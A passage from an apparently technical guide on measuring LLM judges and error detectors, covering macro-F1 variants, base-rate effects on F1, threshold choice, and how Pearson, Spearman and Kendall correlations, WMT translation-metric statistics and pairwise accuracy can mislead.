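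These scores need to be compared with those of random guessing and of physicians. If physicians say "met" with frequency π, a grader that guesses "met" at random with the same frequency has an F1 of about π for "met" and 1 − π for "not met", so its macro-F1 is about 0.5 whatever the value of π. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports 0.709 for the original GPT-4.1 grader and between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme, for physicians compared with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, an open model, and 0.672 for the physicians. A macro-F1 of 0.70 is therefore about as good as a physician's here, though it would be unimpressive if physicians agreed almost perfectly.

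When bad responses are rare, macro-F1 can make a detector look better at finding them than it is. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for bad responses and the F1 for good responses, and the F1 for good responses is close to 1 for almost any program that flags few responses. In the example, the F1 for bad responses is 0.625, but macro-F1 is 0.80.

### Two formulas for macro-F1

Even "macro-F1" has two formulas in the literature, as Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. One computes F1 for each class and averages the results. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. A widely used overview, *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), gives only the second.

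The two formulas give similar scores in the running example (0.800 and 0.810), but Opitz and Burst prove that the gap can approach 0.5 and that the formula with averaged precision and recall never gives the lower score. The gap is large when a detector makes mistakes mostly in one direction. For example, a detector that flags nearly everything might catch all 100 bad responses but also flag 10,000 of 10,100 good ones. Precision is then about 0.01 for the bad class and 1 for the good class, while recall is 1 for the bad class and about 0.01 for the good class. Each class has an F1 of about 0.02, so averaging the two F1 scores also gives about 0.02. Averaged precision and recall are both about 0.505, so the other formula gives about 0.505.

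The two formulas can also rank detectors differently. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the class F1 scores, and ask authors at least to state which formula they used. Opitz later read 42 papers describing classification contests in language processing and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for the evaluation metric. At least one team was put at a disadvantage because it developed its system for one version of macro-F1, unaware that the organisers were using the other.

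### An "F1" without precision

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an F1 score that does not involve precision. For each of 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, a model has to name the earliest wrong step or conclude that every step is correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on the erroneous solutions and its accuracy on the correct ones.

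For a detector that only answers yes or no, the ProcessBench score would be the harmonic mean of recall and specificity. Unlike the ordinary F1, it does not depend on the base rate, and it is zero for a program that flags everything. On the benchmark's hardest subset, 75.9% of the solutions contain an error. A program that always answered "there is an error" would have an ordinary F1 of 0.86 on the yes-or-no question, but its ProcessBench score would be zero because its accuracy on correct solutions would be zero.

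The measure suits the task well, but its name has misled people. *MPBench* (2025), a later benchmark, describes ProcessBench's metric as the F1 of the negative class, which is a different quantity. *GPRM* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting both accuracies beside the combined score. On Olympiad problems, Llama 3.3 70B recognised 94.1% of the correct solutions and located the error in 31.0% of the faulty ones, for a score of 46.7. The two accuracies show that the model failed to locate real errors far more often than it reported errors in correct solutions.

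### The F1 of flagging everything

A program that flags every response has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate. Its F1, with the bad responses as the positive class, is therefore

2 · π · 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π)

Flagging every response gives an F1 score of 0.10 at a base rate of 5% and 0.77 at a base rate of 63%. The example detector's score of 0.625 is far better than flagging everything at its own base rate, but the same score would be poor on a labelled set in which most responses are bad.

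ReaLMistake, the 2024 benchmark by Kamoi and colleagues, is such a set. Its 900 responses come from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on three tasks, and between 62% and 81% of them contain errors, depending on the task and the model. On one task, GPT-4 looked for errors in its own attempts to check a claim against evidence. Its precision was 100%, its recall 6.8% and its F1 12.7 out of 100. The paper reports an F1 of 62.9 for random guessing and concludes that LLM detectors often do worse.

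The F1 of random flagging depends heavily on how many responses are flagged. A program that flags a share q of the responses at random has a precision equal to the base rate π and a recall of q, so its F1 is 2πq/(π + q). The baseline here flags each response with a probability equal to the base rate of 62.9%, which gives an F1 of 62.9. F1 rises with q, up to 77 for flagging every response. GPT-4 flagged only about 4% of the responses, and random flagging at that rate would score 8. GPT-4 was better than random in the sense that all of its flags were correct, when 63% would have been correct by chance. It scored below the baseline because it flagged so few responses.

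Llama 2 70B got an F1 of 69.9 on the same responses, more than five times GPT-4's. Its recall was 83.2%, but its precision was 62.4%, slightly below the base rate, so its flags didn't help identify which responses were wrong.

Flagging every response would have been a harder baseline to beat. Kamoi and colleagues tested 12 models on six sets of responses, and only one of the 72 resulting F1 scores is higher than the score for flagging everything. A later version of GPT-4 scored 90.8 on mathematics problems that Llama 2 had written, where flagging everything scores 88.9. The paper's main finding doesn't depend on any of these baselines, because a detector that misses 93% of the errors is of little use for catching them, and human experts reached an F1 of 95.5 on the same task.

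### How newer models detect errors

These results are out of date, because models that reason at length before answering are much better at finding mistakes. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues already measured an average score of 87.9 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested models on an older benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. Reasoning models beat non-reasoning models of similar and larger size, and came close to perfect scores on some of the benchmark's tasks.

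Some newer models have the opposite fault to GPT-4's. *FinVerBench* (2026) asked models to find errors in financial statements, and in nine of fourteen complete runs the model flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements. Such a model's F1 is close to what it would get by flagging every statement, so it can look respectable if most of the test statements contain errors. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, made no mistakes on one part of the benchmark.

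Finding the exact source of a failure is still hard. In *CatchBench* (2026), models had to identify the decisive mistake in the record of a failed AI agent. GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each named the right step in about half of the runs or slightly fewer.

Because the F1 of any detector changes with the base rate, a ranking of models by F1 may not carry over to real use. The citation checkers tested by Kim and colleagues are a striking case. These F1 scores follow from each detector's recall and false-positive rate:

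| Detector | F1 at 54.2% bad | F1 at 2% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Flagging everything | 0.70 | 0.04 |

On the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than flagging everything, but its low false-positive rate makes it the best of the three when 2% of citations are bad.

### Which threshold maximises F1

If a detector returns scores, developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1. That choice implies how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more error, and a short calculation gives the number.

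F1 is 2TP divided by the number of flagged responses plus the number of bad ones. If the detector flags one more response, which has probability p of being bad, the numerator grows by 2p on average and the denominator by 1. F1 therefore rises if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is where p equals half of F1. For a detector with an F1 of 0.625, flagging another response raises F1 on average if the probability that it is bad is above 0.31.

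A weak detector has a low F1, so under this rule it should flag more responses. In the extreme case, the scores contain no information and every response has the same probability π of being bad. Flagging everything then maximises F1, because π is always above half of 2π/(1 + π), the F1 from flagging everything.

The claim-checking judge of Mulakkayala and colleagues illustrates the rule. Its F1 is 0.58 at a threshold of 0.10, 0.55 at 0.50 and 0.49 at 0.90, so a developer who maximised F1 over these three would choose 0.10. Moving from 0.10 to 0.50 would catch 83 more bad claims but add 451 false alarms, or about five for each extra bad claim caught. A developer willing to accept up to nine should choose 0.50, because moving on to 0.90 would add almost eleven false alarms for each extra bad claim.

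A developer with different priorities can use a weighted version of F1:

Fβ = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

Values of β above 1 favour recall, and values below 1 favour precision. The choice depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of how AI agents on phones recover from failures, used an LLM pipeline to find the first error in each recorded run. It favoured precision because a missed error only reduced the number of examples, while a wrongly reported one gave every later experiment the wrong starting point. A second check of each proposed error raised precision from 87.2% to 90.8% and left recall almost unchanged.

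### Translation metrics as detectors

In *Beyond Correlation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to programs that score machine translations. Researchers had mostly judged such programs by their correlation with human scores, but developers were increasingly using them to discard poor translations from training data. Perrella and colleagues therefore set a score threshold for each program and treated the program as a classifier of good and bad translations. A translation counted as good if professional annotators had found no major errors in it and at most about four minor ones.

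The study treated good translations as the positive class. It set β to 1/√2, which gives a discarded good translation half the weight of a bad one that passes the filter, because bad translations in the training data do more harm than the loss of a few good ones. On translations from Chinese to English, the best program, GEMBA-MQM, had a precision of 82.4%, a recall of 80.0% and an F-score of 81.6.

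The study also includes a baseline with random scores. The threshold that maximised its F-score accepted essentially every translation, giving a precision of 64.1%, a recall of 100% and an F-score of 72.8. The best program, GEMBA-MQM, scored 81.6, less than nine points higher. With bad translations as the positive class instead, the published figures imply that GEMBA-MQM caught about 70% of them, with a precision of about 66%. These two figures are more useful than the F-score of 81.6 to someone who wants to find bad translations.

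Perrella and colleagues chose thresholds in two ways. Choosing the best threshold on the test set shows how well a program could, at best, separate the classes there. Choosing it on an earlier year's data gives a fairer estimate of performance in use, because a developer does not have the labels for new translations. For one program, MetricX-23-QE-XL, the threshold was −3.57 when chosen on the test data and −5.45 when chosen on the earlier data. The lower threshold made the filter much more lenient, raising recall on the test set from 83% to 92% and reducing precision from 78% to 73%. A developer looking only at the F-score would hardly notice this change, because it fell only from 79.6 to 78.6.

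The loss was larger on the stricter task of separating nearly perfect translations from all others, where the same program's score fell from 68.1 to 63.8. The best thresholds also differed between languages. Perrella and colleagues advise setting them on as much labelled data as possible, so that the quirks of one dataset have less influence.

Tuning on test data can also distort a comparison between detectors. Zheng and colleagues needed thresholds for two models that returned scores. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K, the easiest of their four subsets, and then reported results on all four. The larger of the two models, Skywork-PRM-7B, beat their own trained model by 70.8 to 68.2 on GSM8K but clearly lost to it on the other three subsets. Part of the win on GSM8K may come from the tuning, since their own model had no threshold fitted to the test data.

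LLM judges that return only a verdict have no threshold to adjust, but changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Kamoi and colleagues compared a prompt that asked models to detect errors with one that asked whether the response was valid, using the same definition of an error in both. Asking for errors raised recall by 17% on average, and listing "error" as the first of the two answers raised it by 16% or 27%, depending on the wording. The effect varied widely between models and was very small for the strongest ones, whose main problem was low recall.

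## Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation with graded human scores

Precision, recall and F1 need a yes-or-no verdict on every response, but many LLM judges return a grade, and people often do too. A researcher could pick a cutoff and count the mistakes, but most papers on graded scores report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. The usual choices are Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, and their values can differ widely for the same judge.

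### Six responses worked by hand

Suppose a person and an LLM judge each grade six responses from 1 (worst) to 5 (best):

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grade | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Judge's grade | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line on a plot of the judge's grades against the human grades. With x for the human grade, y for the judge's grade and a bar for the average:

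r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The human grades average 4 and the judge's grades average 3.83. The numerator is 10 and the two sums of squares are 12 and 10.83, so r = 10/√130 = 0.88.

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. Tied grades each get the average of the ranks they cover, so the three human 5s, which cover ranks 4, 5 and 6, each get rank 5. The human ranks from A to F are 5, 5, 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 1, and the judge's are 3, 5.5, 3, 5.5, 3 and 1. The Pearson correlation of these ranks is 6.25/15 = 0.42.

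Kendall's τ works on pairs of responses. A pair is concordant if the person and the judge both prefer the same response, and discordant if they prefer opposite ones. A pair with equal grades from either rater is neither. The original version of τ subtracts the discordant pairs from the concordant ones and divides by the number of pairs, so it can't reach 1 when there are ties. The most common correction is tau-b:

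τb = (C − D) / √((C + D + Th)(C + D + Tj))

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, Th counts pairs that only the human grades tie, and Tj counts pairs that only the judge's grades tie. Pairs that both tie drop out entirely. The six responses form 15 pairs:

- Six are concordant: F with each of the other five, and B with E.
- Two are discordant: A with D, and C with D.
- The human grades alone tie three pairs, and the judge's grades alone tie another three.
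- Both tie A with C.

Tau-b is therefore (6 − 2)/√(11 · 11) = 4/11 = 0.36.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, show how the three correlations differ using two made-up sets of scores. One set follows a straight line with some noise, and the other follows a curve but keeps the order perfect. Pearson is much higher for the noisy line, Kendall is much higher for the curve, and Spearman is high for both. They advise reporting both Pearson and Kendall when a straight-line fit and the correct order both matter.

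### One bad response

Leaving out F lowers all three coefficients to −0.17. They are equal because each rater then uses only two grades. Among the five good responses, the judge tends slightly to prefer the ones the person liked less.

The Pearson correlation of 0.88 comes entirely from F. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) proves that Pearson correlation has the same value when computed on the differences between all pairs of scores, so we can see what each pair adds by multiplying the difference in human grades by the difference in the judge's grades. These products add up to 61 for the five pairs that include F and −1 for the other ten.

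One reading is that F inflates the result. Someone who sees 0.88 would expect the judge to tell a 4 from a 5, which it can't do here. Pearson is especially prone to this because it weights a pair by the size of the differences. When Deutsch and colleagues added one extreme point to their noisy line, Pearson rose to 0.99, compared with 0.82 for Kendall.

Statisticians often remove such points. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, do this using only the human scores. They divide each score's distance from the median by 1.483 times the median of those distances, and discard any score whose result is above 2.5. They designed the rule for the average scores of whole translation systems. Applied to the six responses, it would give F a result of 4.7 and discard only F.

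That would be a strange way to validate a detector of bad responses, because F is the one response it has to find. The judge gave F a 1, and any rule that flags grades below 2, 3 or 4 would flag F and nothing else. Confusing 4s with 5s does not change what these rules flag. For detecting bad responses, 0.88 is therefore a fairer summary than −0.17, although one bad response is very little evidence.

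Both readings are right about different uses of the judge, but no coefficient reliably shows which use the judge is good for. In the running example of 1,000 responses, suppose people give the 50 bad ones a 1, half of the good ones a 4 and the other half a 5. One judge gives every bad response a 1 but assigns 4s and 5s to the good ones at random. Another grades the good responses as people do but assigns 4s and 5s to the bad ones at random. A developer flags every response that the judge grades below 4.

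| | Finds the bad responses | Grades only the good ones correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pearson | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Spearman | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Tau-b | 0.17 | 0.86 |

Spearman and Kendall make the judge that misses every bad response look excellent and the perfect detector look nearly worthless. Both treat the difference between a 4 and a 5 much like the difference between a 1 and a 5, and only 17% of the pairs with different human grades contain a bad response, so bad responses have little effect on either coefficient. Pearson gives more weight to large differences, so it ranks the two judges correctly. But the judge with a recall of zero still has a Pearson correlation of 0.52, which many readers would call moderate.

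### A lenient judge can correlate perfectly

Suppose people grade six other responses from 0 to 10, and the judge is two points too generous every time:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grade | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Judge's grade | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

All three coefficients are exactly 1. If the developer flags every response the judge grades below 4, the detector flags nothing, although humans graded two responses below 4.

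Pearson subtracts each rater's average and divides by each rater's spread, so it ignores any constant shift or stretching of the scale. Spearman and Kendall use only the order of the grades, so they would still be 1 if the judge squeezed all its grades between 9 and 10 but kept them in the same order. The average difference between the judge's grades and the humans', here two points, would show the leniency.

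In this example the developer can fix the detector by flagging everything below 6. Choosing the cutoff requires labelled responses, and the recall and precision at that cutoff are then more informative about the detector than the correlation is. A perfect correlation guarantees that a suitable cutoff exists, but a correlation of 0.8 or 0.9 doesn't, because the misplaced responses may be the bad ones.

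### Pooled, within one prompt or between systems

Researchers can compute any of these coefficients at three levels. A pooled correlation puts all responses to all prompts in one list. A within-prompt correlation compares only responses to the same prompt. A system-level correlation first averages the scores of each model's responses, so every model contributes one data point.

The pooled correlation and the correlation within each prompt can have opposite signs. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt get human grades of 5 and 4, and two responses to a hard prompt get 2 and 1. The judge gives the first two 4 and 5, and the other two 1 and 2. The pooled Pearson correlation is 0.80 because both the human and judge grades are higher for the easy prompt. Within each prompt the correlation is −1, so anyone who used the judge to pick the better response would get the worse one both times.

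Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much this matters in practice. GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The study compared the grades with reference scores supplied with the data, then used them to choose the best response to each prompt, breaking ties at random. It measured the result as recovery:

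recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks)

The pooled Pearson correlation was 0.47, but recovery was only 21%. The judge picked the best response for 31.6% of the prompts, while random selection would be expected to do so for 25%.

Most of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's grades and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from the grades and the scores, the correlation fell to 0.27. Ties were a further problem because the judge used only about 20 different grades on a scale from 0 to 100, which left 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal grades.

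Asking the judge to compare two responses directly cut the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed token budget, comparing every pair did worse than grading each response separately.

Landesberg repeated the main analysis with five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Pooled r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
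|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge's pooled correlation is higher than its within-prompt correlation. The within-prompt correlation is in principle a better guide to recovery, but an imperfect one, since Claude Sonnet 4 has a lower within-prompt correlation than GPT-4.1-mini and a higher recovery. Measuring recovery directly is safer if the purpose is to pick responses. Rescaling the judges' grades without changing their order raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged.

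The dataset also contains a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. Including it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four responses apart. When the judge graded two responses differently, it gave the higher grade to the right one in 98.2% of the pairs with an unhelpful response and in 67.6% of the pairs without one. Landesberg concludes that 0.82 overstates the judge's quality and recommends testing it on responses that are as similar to each other as those it will grade in use.

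That is good advice for choosing among decent responses, but someone building a detector would be wrong to leave out the bad ones, so the 98.2% is closer to the relevant figure. It is probably still too optimistic, because a model told to be unhelpful is likely to fail more obviously than one trying to help.

A detector with a fixed threshold applies the same cutoff to responses to every prompt, so pooled correlation seems closest to how it works. But a pooled correlation can come entirely from differences between prompts. DiIanni and Deutsch report that in an evaluation of translation metrics, a scorer that saw only the source text, never the translation, had a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.26 with human scores. This put it 13th of 26, ahead of established metrics such as BERTScore. It had learned which texts are hard to translate. As a detector, it would flag every translation of a difficult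 text and miss every bad translation of an easy one.

### Separating good from bad and good from better

Translation researchers have studied these effects the longest, mainly through WMT, an annual conference that compares translation metrics with professional annotators' judgments. In recent years the annotators have mostly marked individual errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which usually deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error.

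In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) computed Spearman correlations in three ways on English–German translations from 2023. They kept the samples the same size so the results would be comparable.

| Metric | Pooled | Same source text | Same source text, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-23 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

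MetricX-23 is a trained model, and GEMBA-MQM is a prompt for GPT-4. Both correlate much less with human scores when the comparison is among translations of the same text, and less still when all of those translations are good. Part of the second drop is unavoidable, because the human scores for good translations are close together and often equal.

The order of the two metrics also changes, with MetricX-23 ahead on the pooled list and GEMBA-MQM ahead among good translations. GEMBA-MQM had the highest F1 of the metrics tested at identifying translations with no errors, but a developer who chose by pooled correlation would have passed over it. However, GEMBA-MQM often found no errors in GPT-4's translations where human annotators did.

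### Outliers between systems

System-level correlations rest on very few points, often 10 to 20, so a single system can determine the result. Mathur and colleagues recomputed the correlations from WMT's 2019 evaluation after removing outlier systems:

| Metric and languages | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English–German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2, English–German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
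| YiSi-2, English–Russian | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| BLEU, Gujarati–English | 0.83 | 0.97 |

BLEU counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human translation, while YiSi-2 compares the translation with the source text. For English–German, YiSi-2's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human scores, but this depended on the outliers, including one very poor system that YiSi-2 correctly scored low. Among the other 20 systems, its scores were unrelated to the human scores.

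Outliers can also lower a correlation. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor system, which made the overall correlation strongly negative. Removing that system brings the correlation close to zero but hides a serious mistake by the metric. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers. They also identify outliers from human scores alone, because a rule that used the metric's scores as well could discard the metric's own errors.

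Correlations are even less reliable on very small sets of systems. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but replacing the fifth system with the first changed the correlation to −1.

### Why WMT dropped Pearson

WMT has changed its system-level statistic several times. It used Spearman until 2013, according to the history in Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. Spearman penalises a metric equally for swapping two systems in neighbouring ranks, whether they are nearly equal or very different, so the organisers moved to Pearson in 2014. Pearson then turned out to be too sensitive to outliers.

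In 2021 WMT adopted pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs for which the metric and the human annotators rank the same system higher. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) had proposed it because people mostly use metrics to choose between two systems. The paper also found that a metric's scale can differ between languages, which would make a Pearson or Spearman correlation of score differences across languages misleading. Without ties, Kendall's τ equals 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1, so pairwise accuracy brought back the old problem with Spearman of ignoring the size of differences.

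WMT also reported Pearson for a time, but the organisers removed it in 2024. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* that they wanted the evaluation to match the two main uses of metrics, ranking systems and ranking translations of the same text. They argued that few users need a metric to reproduce the absolute human score. However, Pearson doesn't test absolute scores, since a judge that scores every response two points too high can still have a Pearson correlation of 1.

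### Pairwise accuracy with tie calibration

For single translations, WMT uses a version of pairwise accuracy by Deutsch and colleagues that gives credit for ties:

accuracy = (concordant pairs + pairs tied by both) / all pairs

For the six responses at the start, this is (6 + 1)/15 = 0.47. WMT applies it only to pairs of translations of the same source text.

The credit for ties matters because good translations often deserve the same score. In one set of English–German translations, 53% of the pairs had equal human scores, usually because neither translation had any errors. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 error points. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets only the last pair wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the four perfect translations all get different scores. Tau-b is almost the same for both metrics,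 0.78 and 0.77, but the new accuracy is 14/15 = 0.93 for the first and 9/15 = 0.60 for the second.

Tau-b could also be gamed. It is undefined for a text when a metric gives all its translations the same score, and WMT left such texts out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few buckets, which gave all translations of many of the hardest texts the same score. This removed those texts from the average tau-b, which rose by a large margin. The same could happen with an LLM judge that grades from 1 to 5 and gives every response to a difficult prompt a 4. The new accuracy is always defined, so no text drops out.

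But it puts metrics with finely graded scores at a disadvantage, because two of their scores are almost never exactly equal. The trained metric Metric-X gave equal scores to 0.7% of the English–German pairs, compared with 69.6% for a GPT-4 judge. Tie calibration deals with this by counting two scores as tied if they are within a set margin of each other. For each metric, it tries different margins and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the test set.

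When most pairs are tied, a metric can score well on this accuracy by always predicting a tie, just as a detector can score well on ordinary accuracy by never flagging a response when bad responses are rare. On English–Spanish in 2024, the best metric scored 0.689. The scorer that saw only the source text gave equal scores to all translations of a text and reached 0.680, which implies that 68% of the pairs had equal human scores. BLEU also scored 0.680. A useless metric can reach the same value if calibration widens its margin until every pair counts as a tie, so a result on such data means little without the score for always predicting a tie.

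### Soft pairwise accuracy

*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) notes that ties are less of a problem when comparing systems, because averages over many translations are rarely equal. However, some differences between systems are too small to trust. If annotators can barely separate two systems, a metric gains or loses ordinary pairwise accuracy almost at random.

The soft pairwise accuracy of Thompson and colleagues replaces each preference with a p-value. To compare systems i and j, a program randomly swaps their scores on individual texts, recomputes the difference between the two averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. It is close to 0 if i is clearly better, close to 1 if j is clearly better, and about 0.5 if the scores can't separate them. The program does this once with the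 human scores and once with the metric's scores. Each pair of systems then contributes:

1 − |p from human scores − p from metric scores|

Soft pairwise accuracy is one minus the absolute difference between the human and metric p-values, averaged over all pairs of systems. If the two p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, the human scores and the metric very slightly favor different systems. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gives this pair 0, while the soft version gives it 0.90. If the human p-value is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.45, both favor the same system, but only the human scores show a clear difference. The pair then gets 1 from the ordinary version and 0.57 from the soft one. An outlier system has limited influence because p-values stay between 0 and 1 however bad the system is.

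Soft pairwise accuracy also separates metrics better. For English–German in 2022, ordinary pairwise accuracy gave the 21 metrics 11 different values, with five metrics sharing one value. Soft pairwise accuracy gave 21 different values and raised the number of statistically significant differences between metrics from 108 to 163, out of 210 comparisons.

WMT kept both measures in 2025. The results, which Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, show how much the level matters for LLM judges. These are averages over 14 language pairs:

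| Scorer | Between systems (soft pairwise accuracy) | Single translations (accuracy with ties) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |

YiSi-1 and chrF are simple programs that measure similarity to a human translation, which the two LLM judges did not see. The LLM judges were better than these programs at ranking systems but clearly worse at ranking single translations. Lavie and colleagues call the simple programs' strong results surprising and cannot fully explain them. The LLMs are old now, and newer ones may do better on single translations. Still, a developer who knew only the first column would have expected Claude 4 to judge individual outputs well.

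### The case for a different Pearson

DiIanni and Deutsch see a weakness in each of three measures that WMT has used for single translations. Accuracy over pairs gives a trivial difference the same weight as a disastrous one, so many small errors can outweigh a few serious ones. Pooled Pearson accounts for the size of differences but also compares translations of different texts. Averaging Pearson correlations computed separately for each text avoids that, but each correlation is then based on few translations. If all translations of a text are perfect except for one with a minor slip, that translation becomes an extreme outlier.

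Their proposal, Pairwise Difference Pearson, takes the score difference for every pair of translations of the same text, then computes one Pearson correlation over the differences from all texts. It includes each pair in both directions so that the order of the systems doesn't matter. When every prompt has the same number of responses, the result equals the within-prompt correlation that Landesberg uses, because differences between pairs contain the same information as differences from the prompt's average.

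They tested the proposal on scorers that should do badly. On English–German in 2024, the scorer that was given only the source text got exactly 0 and came joint last. Another scorer was given the translation but not the source, so it could judge fluency but could not check the meaning. It ranked 6th of 26 by accuracy with tie calibration and 16th by the new measure. On 2023 data, they also entered two further rounds of human annotation as if they were metrics. The new measure ranked these first and second, whereas accuracy with tie calibration ranked them fifth and eighth. This result favours the new measure only if people are still better raters than the metrics.

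In the experiment most relevant to detecting bad responses, DiIanni and Deutsch built artificial scorers that each detected one category of error perfectly and no others. Under the new measure, a scorer's result depended more on the average severity of the errors it detected (a Spearman correlation of 0.74) than on how common they were (0.40). Under accuracy with ties, it depended more on how common the errors were (0.66) than on their average severity (0.30). A developer who cares about rare and serious failures would want the result to depend more on severity.

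The drawback is the familiar sensitivity to outliers. When DiIanni and Deutsch changed a single score to an extreme value, their measure and pooled Pearson degraded more than the alternatives. They consider this acceptable because researchers can find extreme scores by inspection and limit them. With bad responses, someone first has to check whether the extreme score is a data error or a real failure, because limiting the score of a real failure would reduce its weight.

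WMT did not adopt the proposal for its 2025 ranking. WMT (2026) has since added a task that requires a yes-or-no answer on whether a translation is free of errors, instead of a grade.

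## Correlation with a rare yes-or-no label

Many detectors give each response a score, while human labelers only mark it as bad or not bad. Researchers can still correlate the scores with the labels, but when few responses are bad, the correlation is usually low even for a detector that makes no mistakes.

### Why a perfect detector gets a low correlation

Suppose a detector gives each of the 1,000 responses in the running example a different score, and all 50 bad responses score worse than all 950 good ones. Its AUC is 1, and a threshold between the two groups would flag exactly the bad responses, but its tau-b is only 0.31.

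The 1,000 responses form 499,500 pairs, and 50 × 950 = 47,500 of them consist of one bad and one good response. The detector orders all of these correctly. In the other 452,000 pairs the human labels are equal but the detector's scores differ, and these pairs enlarge the denominator of tau-b:

τb = 47,500 / √(47,500 × 499,500) = 0.31

In a large labelled set, a share 2π(1 − π) of all pairs consists of one bad and one good response. An imperfect detector orders a fraction AUC of these correctly and the rest wrongly, so concordant minus discordant pairs is 2·AUC − 1 times their number. Dividing as before gives:

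τb = (2·AUC − 1) · √(2π(1 − π))

The formula for Spearman takes one more step. The Pearson correlation between any score and a yes-or-no label is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores and multiplied by √(π(1 − π)). For Spearman, the scores are ranks, which we can write as fractions from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Evenly spread fractions have a standard deviation of 1/√12. A bad response ranks worse than half of the bad ones and a fraction AUC of the good ones, on average, so its average rank is π/2 + (1 − π)·AUC. By the same reasoning, the average for a good response is π(1 − AUC) + (1 − π)/2. The difference is AUC − 1/2, which gives:

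ρ = (2·AUC − 1) · √(3π(1 − π))

Both formulas assume that the detector's scores have no ties. They agree with the relations in *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) and with the one that *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R²* (Dey and Zipunnikov, 2019) gives for Kendall's τ without the correction for ties. Without that correction, the maximum τ is even lower, at 2π(1 − π), or about 0.10 when 5% of responses are bad.

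The table gives the highest value that each coefficient can reach. The last column is for a good but imperfect detector.

| Base rate | Spearman ceiling | Tau-b ceiling | Pearson ceiling, normal scores | Spearman at AUC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

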